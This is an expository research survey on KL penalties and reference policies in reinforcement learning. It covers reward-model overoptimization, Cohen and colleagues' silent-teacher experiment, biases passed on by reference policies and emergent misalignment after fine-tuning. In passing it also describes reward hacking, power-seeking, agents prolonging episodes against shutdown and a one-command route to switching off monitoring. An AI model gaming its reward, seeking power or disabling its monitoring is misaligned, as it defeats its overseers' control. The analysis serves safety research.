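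Whether variety is worth keeping depends on the use. A model of what people might say should cover many answers, but an agent that has to choose one action should usually choose the best. Designers who want ten different drafts can also reward difference directly. The stronger reason to keep the prior is that human data contain information that a hand-written reward leaves out, as Jaques and colleagues argued for melodies.

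The Bayesian view separates choosing the target distribution from training a network to match it, which are easy to confuse. It gives little guidance on the choice of β, as Korbak and colleagues admit. It also doesn't guarantee variety in practice, given the collapse that Dymetman expects at small β. Like quantilizing from a fairly safe distribution, it gives safe results only if the prior is good enough to withstand errors in the evidence.

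### Errors in the reward

If the proxy reward is wrong, Bayesian updating can make a good prior worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this starts to happen. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models trained to predict its labels supplied the proxy reward. The policies were GPT-3 models already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so training began from a human-like policy.

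Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The true reward followed d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and d·(a − b·ln d) for PPO, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats.

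Most of their reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the true reward at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty is no better than early stopping at preventing bad changes while allowing good ones. The result doesn't count against the reference policy, though, because a run that stops early also stays close to the human-like policy it started from.

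Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training the language model Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, with no KL penalty and with penalties of four different strengths. In every run, evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar *reward hacking*, meaning that the policy had learned to exploit errors in its reward.

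How large a KL budget is worth having depends on how much is known about the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed:

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the gap between the best of many normal draws and the average grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Beyond that point, extra divergence gains nothing and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

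With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget is about 13 nats, and ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and the prediction explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Their proof requires the reference policy to pick responses without regard to their rewards, but not to be human-like. In this model, the comparison data limit the useful budget, so a more human-like reference policy doesn't increase it.

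### Biases that the reference passes on

The reference policy can distort the result even when the reward is right. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reward model that predicts people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the designers want the trained policy to match those proportions. With β = 1, the trained policy matches them only if the reference policy was equally likely to give either answer. If the reference favoured A by 90 to 10, the trained policy picks A 93% of the time, but if it favoured B by 90 to 10, the trained policy picks A only 14% of the time, although most people prefer A.

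Stopping early reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Replacing KL with a related measure of divergence doesn't remove it either. The bias can be extreme. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy usually gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability.

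In their remedy, a uniform reference makes the policy fairer between sensible answers, while a human-imitating reference excludes nonsense. In theory, an entropy bonus of the right size, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, makes the policy match people's preferences exactly. On its own, though, the bonus didn't produce natural language. Their working version uses it for answers that are reasonably likely under the human-imitating model and keeps the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. Matching the spread of people's preferences isn't always the right goal, since a model should answer a factual question correctly every time.

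When an automatic grader accepts some wrong answers, a KL penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's rate of cheating, meaning the share of accepted answers that are wrong (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026). In one setting in that paper, training had made accepted wrong answers rarer than they were in the reference. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 cancelled this improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains more generally that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change, because it depends on the two policies and not on which answers are correct.

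A policy can even concentrate on the reference's worst behaviour. As *ARMOR* (2026) notes, the reverse KL doesn't penalise a policy for abandoning the reference's good methods, so training can settle on a shortcut that the reference takes occasionally.

### Why an imitator may do what people never would

All these problems would remain even if the reference policy copied people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues show that an imperfect copy adds a more serious problem.

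Training an imitator keeps KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty then keeps KL(trained‖imitator) small. KL(trained‖people) can still be large, because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A trained policy that matches the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. Reinforcement learning can even make the action certain with a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator.

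Cohen and colleagues argue that in new situations even an ideal imitator can't reduce the 1% to zero. They consider a *Bayesian imitator*, which keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave and averages their predictions, giving more weight to hypotheses that have predicted well. In their version, called Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simple hypotheses begin with more weight.

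For any program that predicts the demonstrators well, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event E and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions, so past data cannot favour the first over the second. The second program is longer by only Δ bits, the number needed to describe E, the reward function, and how close to the maximum reward the policy should get, plus a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The imitator therefore gives the second program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The same holds for every other program, so when E happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ).

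The theorem follows from this. For any reward function and any event that has never happened before, there is a policy that gets nearly the maximum reward after the event and diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69·Δ nats. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how careful the demonstrators were. The agent can imitate people perfectly until the event without adding any divergence, which leaves the full Δ bits for afterwards.

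For example, if Δ is 100 bits, the switch takes about 69 nats. A lifetime KL budget of 10 nats might rule it out, but an agent allowed 0.01 nats per step accumulates 69 nats in 6,900 steps. Under a penalty with β = 0.1, the agent loses 6.9 units of reward by switching. If the switch brings in one extra unit per step, the agent recovers that loss after seven steps.

More demonstrations barely help. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because simple events gradually occur, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. Their proof relies on the fact that reaching a new time step is always an unprecedented event, and some later time steps, such as step 10¹⁰⁰, have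 very short descriptions. They compare the persistence of simple unprecedented events to the experience of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

One limit of the theorem is that it concerns high reward, which is harmful only if the best way to get it is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume this, with the example of an agent that takes control of its own reward. Another limit is that the description of how close to the maximum the policy should get includes the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and that number may be hard to describe briefly. Finally, nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues treat it as an idealisation of careful, open-minded prediction, and argue that a failure in this ideal case should worry people building better predictors. As a remedy, they propose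 an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which had been trained only to predict text. They set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's, with Mixtral as its reference policy. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

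They first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the policy found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty made little difference, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. So they built a network that kept the total KL over an episode within a budget, and trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others.

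The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and many such replies fit into 256 tokens when both sides are silent. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of it at the start to establish the silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it added little KL divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't force the silence reliably, but it used nearly all of its budget trying to.

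GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with less optimisation, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimised judged better | Less optimised judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policies | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policies | 88.7% | 96.0% |
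| 10-nat against 20-nat policies | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length but kept the total KL budgets the same, the average divergence per token halved. The share of empty replies from the teacher stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

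Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student's worries with silence. Behavior that rare can be made nearly certain with 10 nats of KL divergence, so they infer that the policies are further from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they had no data on real teachers. The experiment does show that reinforcement learning can find a simple pattern to which the imitator gives some probability, and exploit it with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the general claim that the policies with the highest reward are simple. Silence probably earns the most reward here, but that isn't why it is simple. Cohen and colleagues also say that the outcome was far from catastrophic.

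### Imitators that are too certain

Ordinary neural networks can also fail in the opposite way, by giving too little probability to alternatives in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policies had learned from expert demonstrations. For each situation, such a policy gives an average action and a variance, which measures how much its actions spread around that average. Ideally, the variance would be large in situations far from the demonstrations, where the network has little data. But in one task, in which a robotic hand opens a door, the variance shrank almost to zero in those situations.

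This makes the penalty strongest where the imitator knows least. For policies of this kind, the KL divergence contains the term

(μ − μ_ref)² / (2σ_ref²),

where μ and μ_ref are the average actions of the trained and reference policies, and σ_ref is the reference policy's standard deviation, the square root of its variance. If the two averages differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 nats when σ_ref is 0.5, but 50 nats when σ_ref is 0.05 and 5,000 when it is 0.005. In unfamiliar situations, the penalty therefore drags the trained policy towards an action that is little better than a guess. Training becomes slow and unstable, and the final policy is worse.

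Setting a minimum variance prevents the divergence from exploding, but Rudner and colleagues argue that the variance must also increase with distance from the demonstrations. They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from its data. Agents trained with this reference outperformed the best existing methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

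But their solution makes the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe harder to avoid. If a reference policy spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar situations, the KL penalty does little to discourage any particular action there, so the reward determines what the agent does. That helped in the robot tasks, where Rudner and colleagues measured success by the reward itself. With a faulty reward, it would leave the agent least constrained in situations where no person has shown it how to behave. A narrow reference policy isn't safe either, since it holds the agent to a guess that may be dangerous.

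### How far human-likeness helps

A human-imitating reference helps most in familiar situations, against harms that people rarely commit and rarely write about. Unfamiliar situations keep its harm rate above some minimum, however careful the demonstrators are. Suppose that the demonstrators never cause a certain harm, that one episode in 10,000 contains a situation unlike anything in the data, and that the imitator causes the harm in one in 1,000 of those episodes. Its overall harm rate is then one in ten million. With R/β = 10, training can raise that to about 0.2%, or one episode in 450.

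Developers would also struggle to detect the floor. If they sample N episodes from the imitator and see no harm, they can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about 3/N. Detecting a rate of one in ten million would take around 30 million episodes. Confirming that the imitator's rate is below 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹, the level that keeps the trained policy's harm rate below one in a million, would take about 67 billion. The samples would also have to include the kinds of new situations that the agent will meet later.

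Staying close to human behaviour also limits what an agent can achieve. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy where the proxy reward is accurate, but limits how much the policy can learn. Cohen and colleagues expect that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also hold back superhuman ability. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), if the reference policy isn't good enough at the task, designers have to choose between a strong penalty that keeps the agent mediocre and a weak one that lets it exploit errors in the reward. That work deals with cases where no good reference policy exists, and an agent trained from scratch also lacks one.

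## Random and uniform reference policies

An agent trained from scratch has no human-imitating policy to stay close to, but its designers can always use a uniform policy or the agent's own untrained network as the reference. Neither contains information about people or the task.

### The entropy bonus

If an agent has |A| actions, the uniform policy gives each of them a probability of 1/|A|. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

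KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) · |A| ) = ln|A| − H(π),

where H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a) is the entropy of the policy. With four actions, ln|A| is 1.39 nats. A policy that picks one action 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.94 nats, so its divergence from the uniform policy is 0.45 nats. A policy that always picks the same action has zero entropy and a divergence of 1.39.

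Since ln|A| is a constant, the KL penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic and other maximum-entropy methods. The uniform reference gives every action the same probability, so the closed-form solution for a single choice reduces to π_opt(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/β). Only the rewards determine which actions are more probable.

Designers add the entropy bonus mainly to make the agent explore. Without it, an agent that finds a small reward early may settle on the actions that led there and never try the others. The bonus also gives some robustness to errors in the reward, but designers usually choose its weight to help the agent learn. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that soft actor-critic needs tuning, especially of this weight. Some algorithms instead hold the average entropy at a target, which amounts to a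 KL budget measured from the uniform policy. Hafner and colleagues report that this method explores slowly when rewards are rare and ends with lower performance when they are frequent.

The bonus and the penalty differ when episodes vary in length, because the ln|A| term is added at every step and its total depends on the number of steps. With ten actions and β = 0.1, an agent that acts at random for 100 extra steps gains 23 units of reward from the bonus but incurs no penalty. If the bonus counts towards future returns, as in soft actor-critic, the agent has a reason to prolong the episode. This would matter if switching the agent off ended the episode.

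An entropy bonus also weakens any other reference that the designers use. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, train policies for simulated robots under a KL penalty towards the actions of a planning algorithm, and consider adding an entropy bonus for exploration. With weight λ on the penalty and α on the bonus, the optimal policy is

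π_opt(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(λ/(λ+α)) · exp( r(a)/(λ+α) ).

Adding an entropy bonus to a safe reference policy averages it with a uniform one. The exponent on π_ref is below 1, which flattens the reference. If the KL penalty and the entropy bonus have equal weights, the optimal policy starts from the square root of each reference probability. Suppose a human-imitating reference chooses between two actions and takes the harmful one once in a million times. With equal weights and no difference in reward, the trained policy takes it about once in a thousand times.

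### Randomly initialised networks

A network with random parameters usually doesn't produce a uniform policy. Its last layer produces a score for each action, and a higher score means a higher probability. If all the scores are zero, the policy is exactly uniform. Random parameters give unequal scores, so the untrained policy assigns arbitrarily higher probabilities to some actions, and these tend to be the same actions in similar situations.

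For any reference policy, the average cost of making an action certain, taken over all the actions equally, is

(1/|A|) · Σ ln( 1/π_ref(a) ) = ln|A| + KL(uniform‖π_ref).

Arbitrary preferences in the reference policy raise the average penalty above ln|A|. The excess is KL(uniform ‖ reference), which is positive whenever the reference policy favors some actions over others. For example, suppose an untrained network has ten actions and gives one of them a probability of 55% and the others 5% each. If the action that a task requires is unrelated to the network's preferences, the penalty for taking it averages 2.76 nats, compared with 2.30 under the uniform policy.

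The preferences also give some behaviours a low KL divergence by accident. If the favoured action is "drive forward", twenty steps straight ahead add 12 nats instead of 46, though another random initialisation might favour turning left. Whether driving forward is useful or dangerous depends on what is in front of the agent.

Designers can avoid this arbitrariness by setting the last layer's weights to zero before training. Hafner and colleagues do this for the networks that predict rewards and returns, because large random predictions slowed early learning. The same change to the policy network would make the starting policy uniform.

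### The price of exact actions

Under a uniform reference, one exact action costs ln|A| nats, and the chain rule adds up the costs over an episode. A sequence of k exact actions costs

k · ln|A| nats,

whatever the actions do. With ten actions, a harmful shortcut that takes five exact steps costs 11.5 nats. After the fifth step, the agent can act at random at no further cost. A useful task that takes twenty exact steps costs 46 nats. Any KL budget large enough for the useful task is therefore large enough for the shortcut, with 34.5 nats left over.

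A penalty with a fixed β favours the shortcut in a different way. The uniform policy completes the shortcut once in 10⁵ attempts and the useful task once in 10²⁰. If the two earn the same reward, the optimal policy takes the shortcut 10¹⁵ times as often. For the two to be equally likely, the useful task must earn 34.5·β more reward, which is 3.45 units at β = 0.1.

Most tasks can be done in more than one way, which lowers the KL divergence they require. If half of the ten actions are acceptable at each step, each step adds ln(2), or 0.69 nats, and the twenty-step task requires 13.9 nats. Under a uniform reference, an outcome requires a large KL divergence if random actions are unlikely to produce it.

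A uniform reference policy does protect against harm that requires a long, exact sequence of actions. Suppose an agent types on a keyboard with 50 keys, and switching off its monitoring takes one exact command of 30 characters. Random typing would practically never produce that command, so typing it deliberately adds 117 nats of KL divergence. But a useful command of the same length also adds 117 nats, so the agent can't do useful work of that complexity unless its designers set the KL limit high enough to allow the harmful command too. A reference that imitates humans can separate the two, because people often type the useful command and almost never type the harmful one.

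In some environments, a single choice can require as much KL divergence from a uniform reference policy as the whole twenty-step task. Diplomacy is a board game in which players secretly write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions on a turn, so always choosing one particular action means a divergence of at least 46 nats. A player can have up to 17 units, with an average of 26 valid orders for each. If all 17 units have 26 orders, there are about 10²⁴ combinations, and the divergence is about 55 nats.

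Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France would be strong, except that Austria has exactly two actions that dislodge a French unit. Random sampling finds one of the two about once in a million tries. When they sampled new candidate actions uniformly during training, the results were poor. Slightly changing good actions worked better, because an action similar to a good one is much more likely to be good than a random one. Their agents did learn without human data, but their candidate actions didn't come from a uniform policy.

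The KL penalty for a behaviour also depends on how the designers define the actions, so a uniform reference policy is less neutral than it looks. If they add nine more buttons that do the same thing as an existing one, the uniform policy does that thing more often, although the agent's abilities haven't changed. If they replace a long series of key presses with a single command, the penalty for a behaviour might fall from 40 nats to two or three.

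### Harm from random behaviour

Random behaviour can itself be dangerous. Imagine a robot that, when it moves at random through a room full of glassware, breaks something on 1% of its steps. Over an episode of 100 steps, the uniform policy has a 63% chance of breaking something. If the reward doesn't account for breakages, and episodes with and without them score equally well, the optimal policy under a KL penalty also has a 63% chance of breaking something, whatever the value of β.

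Suppose the designers subtract 1 unit of reward for an episode with a breakage. If the robot's choices alone decide what breaks, the harm rate falls to about one in 13,000 at β = 0.1, but it is 39% at β = 1 and 61% at β = 10. Raising β strengthens the KL penalty, which makes this robot more dangerous by pulling it back towards random movement. If the reference policy instead imitated careful people and the reward encouraged harm, a stronger KL penalty would lower the harm rate towards theirs.

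The uniform policy is safest where actions have small effects that the agent can undo. A program that picks chess moves at random loses games but does no damage, whereas a program that picked actions the same way in a bank's payment system would move money at random.

### Power-seeking with a uniform base

Some researchers worry that agents with many different goals would all try to keep themselves running and gain resources, since these help with almost any goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that optimising mildly doesn't remove this tendency when the agent starts from a uniform distribution over outcomes.

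Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and a fruit is the best outcome in four of them. An agent that maximises utility therefore survives in four of the six cases, because survival leads to more outcomes than death does.

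Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem concerns *retargetable* decision procedures, whose choices designers can redirect by rearranging the utilities. If a set of outcomes B contains n copies of a smaller set A, then for the retargetable procedures they study, at least n times as many rearrangements of any utility function make the agent more likely to choose B than A as do the reverse. They call this tendency power-seeking when the agent has to keep its options open to reach B.

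Their list of procedures includes choosing the best of k random outcomes and quantilizing from a uniform distribution over outcomes. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer with q = 2/3 picks at random from the two outcomes with the highest utility. If death is one of them, it is equally likely to die or survive. Otherwise it always survives, so no ordering of the utilities makes it more likely to die than to survive.

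The list also includes choosing each outcome with probability proportional to exp(utility/T), where T is a constant. This rule has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty with a uniform reference over outcomes, where T replaces β. The table gives Pac-Man's probability of survival under this rule.

| Utility of death | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (best outcome) | 0.7% | 33% | 65% |
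| 5 (middle outcome) | 99.3% | 76% | 67% |
| 0 (worst outcome) | over 99.9% | 91% | 68% |

At β above about 10.4, Pac-Man probably survives even when death has the highest utility. A strong penalty makes him follow the uniform reference, under which he survives two times out of three because two of the three outcomes are fruits. The penalty therefore can't remove a preference for the larger set of outcomes, since the reference already favors that set.

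The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real agents. For the procedures above, Turner and Tadepalli assume that the set of options is finite and that the larger set contains exact copies of the smaller one. "Most" utility functions means most rearrangements of a given function. Designers don't choose rewards at random from these rearrangements, and a reward for staying still would produce an agent that stays still. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build a misaligned agent that seeks power.

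The most important limit for a KL penalty is that the distribution has to be uniform over *outcomes*. A policy that is uniform over *actions* behaves differently. Turner and Tadepalli contrast a driver who turns the steering wheel at random with one who drives to a random destination. They analyse Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly traps and many rooms. Most of the possible final screens lie outside the first room, so an agent that picks a final screen at random will almost always leave that room, while an agent that presses buttons at random will rarely get out.

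In reinforcement learning, designers normally apply the penalty to actions. Each step that requires a specific action on the way to a distant outcome then adds to the KL divergence, so the penalty discourages power-seeking that requires a long plan. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since the agent's choice depends on the number of steps as well as on the utilities. But the penalty discourages useful long plans just as much, and once β is small enough for the agent to carry those out, it does little to prevent power-seeking plans of similar length.

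Turner and Tadepalli also argue, less formally, that better learning algorithms are easier to retarget. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward for the collected items would make it leave. A better explorer can learn to leave whenever doing so earns more reward. On this view, agents trained from uninformed references have mostly been harmless because they couldn't find complicated strategies, and that protection disappears as exploration improves.

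### Coverage

An uninformed reference can also prevent an agent from learning anything useful. *Coverage* is how much probability the reference policy gives to the behaviour that training is meant to find. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response:

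C = max over y of π_opt(y) / π_ref(y).

A large C means poor coverage. C is at most exp(R/β), which is also the upper bound on how much training with a KL penalty can multiply a harm rate.

Foster and colleagues study algorithms that learn about possible responses by sampling them from a model. They prove that in the worst case, any such algorithm needs roughly C samples, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller, unless it queries the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses. The result covers policies whose log-ratio to the reference is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as when developers train only the last layer of a network. In the proof, a single hidden response earns a high reward, and the reference almost never produces it. The algorithm can either search through the possible weights, which takes exponentially long when there are many features, or keep sampling until it finds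 the response.

For the twenty-step task with ten actions, making the useful sequence likely means multiplying its probability by almost 10²⁰. Finding it by chance would take about 10²⁰ attempts, or some 3,200 years at a billion attempts per second. If a human-imitating policy completed the task once in 10,000 attempts, 10,000 samples would be enough.

A strong penalty makes the optimal policy easy to find but useless. With R/β = 10, the policy completes the task less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The designers need R/β to be about 46 or more to make completion likely, which also makes the five-step shortcut almost certain.

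The limit applies to computation, not to the amount of feedback. XPO, an existing algorithm, selects informative responses, so the number of rewards it needs doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently in general. Foster and colleagues propose a method that draws many responses from the reference and collects rewards only for those that would add new information. It needs few rewards, but the number of samples still grows with C.

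Learning step by step can avoid much of this computation. Foster and colleagues define a second coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any single step. With ten actions and a uniform reference, this is at most 10, while C can be 10²⁰. They give an algorithm whose computation depends on the smaller number. The algorithm must be able to return to earlier points in an episode, and the optimal policy must have the same simple form at every step. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. The result fits the common observation that agents can learn long tasks from scratch if they get some sign of progress along the way. Such signs make a behaviour easier to find, but they don't change its distance from the reference policy, which is still 46 nats for the twenty exact steps.

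### Minecraft with and without human data

Two projects in the video game Minecraft show how much these limits matter in practice. Both teams wanted an agent to find diamonds in a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a series of tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play Minecraft and recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used the recordings to train a network that infers a player's actions from video. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, and a second network learned to imitate the players in them. They then trained the imitator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They added a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the imitator so that the agent wouldn't lose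 skills it had learned from people before it could use them.

The agent had the same controls as a human player and chose an action 20 times a second. Collecting a single log from a tree directly in front of it takes 60 consecutive attack actions. Baker and colleagues put a naive random policy's chance of this at one in 2⁶⁰, which corresponds to 42 nats. Their runs led to very different results:

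| Starting policy | KL penalty towards the starting policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Not applicable | Almost no reward; never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Imitator of all the videos | Yes | Reward of about 13; made furnaces but couldn't smelt iron |
| Imitator trained further on early-game videos | Yes | Reward of about 25; found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes |
| Imitator trained further on early-game videos | No | Stalled after 100,000 episodes, with only wooden items and crafting tables |

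The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and ten minutes to play made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The random run started from different parameters and also lacked a human-imitating reference, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The last two rows do, because they differ only in the penalty. Baker and colleagues think the agent without the penalty forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while learning to chop wood. The penalty kept those skills available until the agent was ready to use them, but only because the reference already had them. A penalty towards a random network would have preserved random behaviour. The failure to smelt iron in the second row is probably a coverage problem. Baker and colleagues suggest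 that the first imitator was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials.

Hafner and colleagues later showed that an agent could find diamonds with no human data. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and what rewards it will get after each action. The agent practises on the model's predictions, which gives it far more experience than it could get from the game alone. Every agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, using one GPU for nine days. VPT's imitator took nine days to train on 720 GPUs.

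The comparison is not quite fair to VPT, because Hafner and colleagues used easier controls. They took the action set from an earlier Minecraft competition and followed previous work in making blocks easier to break, since an agent that picks its actions at random has trouble holding a key down for long. This removes the need for the 60 exact actions in a row that made wood so hard to get. The controls can't explain the whole result, because several other strong algorithms they tested got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. The rewards also helped, because they marked the agent's progress through the sequence of 12 items it had to discover.

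*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces *Dreamer 4*, a later system in the same series that went back to training on recorded experience. It found diamonds without interacting with the game during training, and used 100 times less data than VPT's agent of the same kind.

DreamerV3 has an entropy bonus, and so an implicit uniform reference, but the bonus has a weight of only 0.0003, with returns scaled down to a range of about 1. With ten actions, it is worth at most 0.0007 per step. If we treat it as a KL penalty with that β, the cap exp(R/β) has more than 1,400 digits, which is too large to rule anything out. At β = 0.1, the cap would be 22,000, but choosing one of ten actions with certainty would incur a penalty of 0.23 units of reward. The penalty for five such choices would exceed the entire range of returns, and an episode in Minecraft can last 36,000 steps.

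## Reference policies produced by reinforcement learning

A uniform policy and an untrained network hold no information about which behaviour is useful or harmful. Earlier training can supply this information, even without human data. Designers can train an agent on rewards, freeze a copy, and use the copy as the reference policy for the next stage. Language-model developers do much the same when they use a checkpoint from one reinforcement learning run as the reference for another.

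The closed-form solution shows what such a reference contains. Suppose the first stage trains on a reward r₁ with penalty β₁ and reference π_0. The second stage takes the resulting policy as its reference and trains on r₂ with penalty β₂. If both stages reach their optimum, the final policy is

π(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂ ).

The first reward keeps its full weight in the second stage, even though nobody computes it any more. Suppose r₁ penalizes harmful responses by 1 unit and β₁ is 0.1. The odds of a harmful response then fall by a factor of about 22,000. If r₂ scores harmful and harmless responses alike, the odds stay at this lower level. If r₂ gives harmful responses 1 unit more and β₂ is also 0.1, the two terms cancel and the odds return to their value under π_0. If β₂ is 0.05 instead, the odds rise to about 22,000 times their value under π_0.

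The reference also preserves the mistakes in r₁. If raters in the first stage preferred flattering answers, the reference policy learns to flatter, and the KL penalty in the second stage discourages the new policy from unlearning it.

For a language model, π_0 is still a model of human text, so the product keeps a human-like factor however many stages follow. When an agent is trained from scratch, π_0 is a random network, so any non-random behaviour in its reference policy comes from the rewards of earlier stages and how training optimised them.

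### Fine-tuning a model that already behaves well

The best tests of a fixed, post-trained reference concern *emergent misalignment*. When developers fine-tune a well-behaved chat model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as code with hidden security flaws, the model may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models could produce such a model without noticing.

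Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to prevent this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine or security, with 5,400 examples in each set. One defence was a KL penalty towards the original model. They asked each model 24 open-ended general questions and had GPT-4o-mini score the replies. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also tested each model on new questions from its own training subject.

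| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | With KL penalty | Misaligned on the training subject, no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
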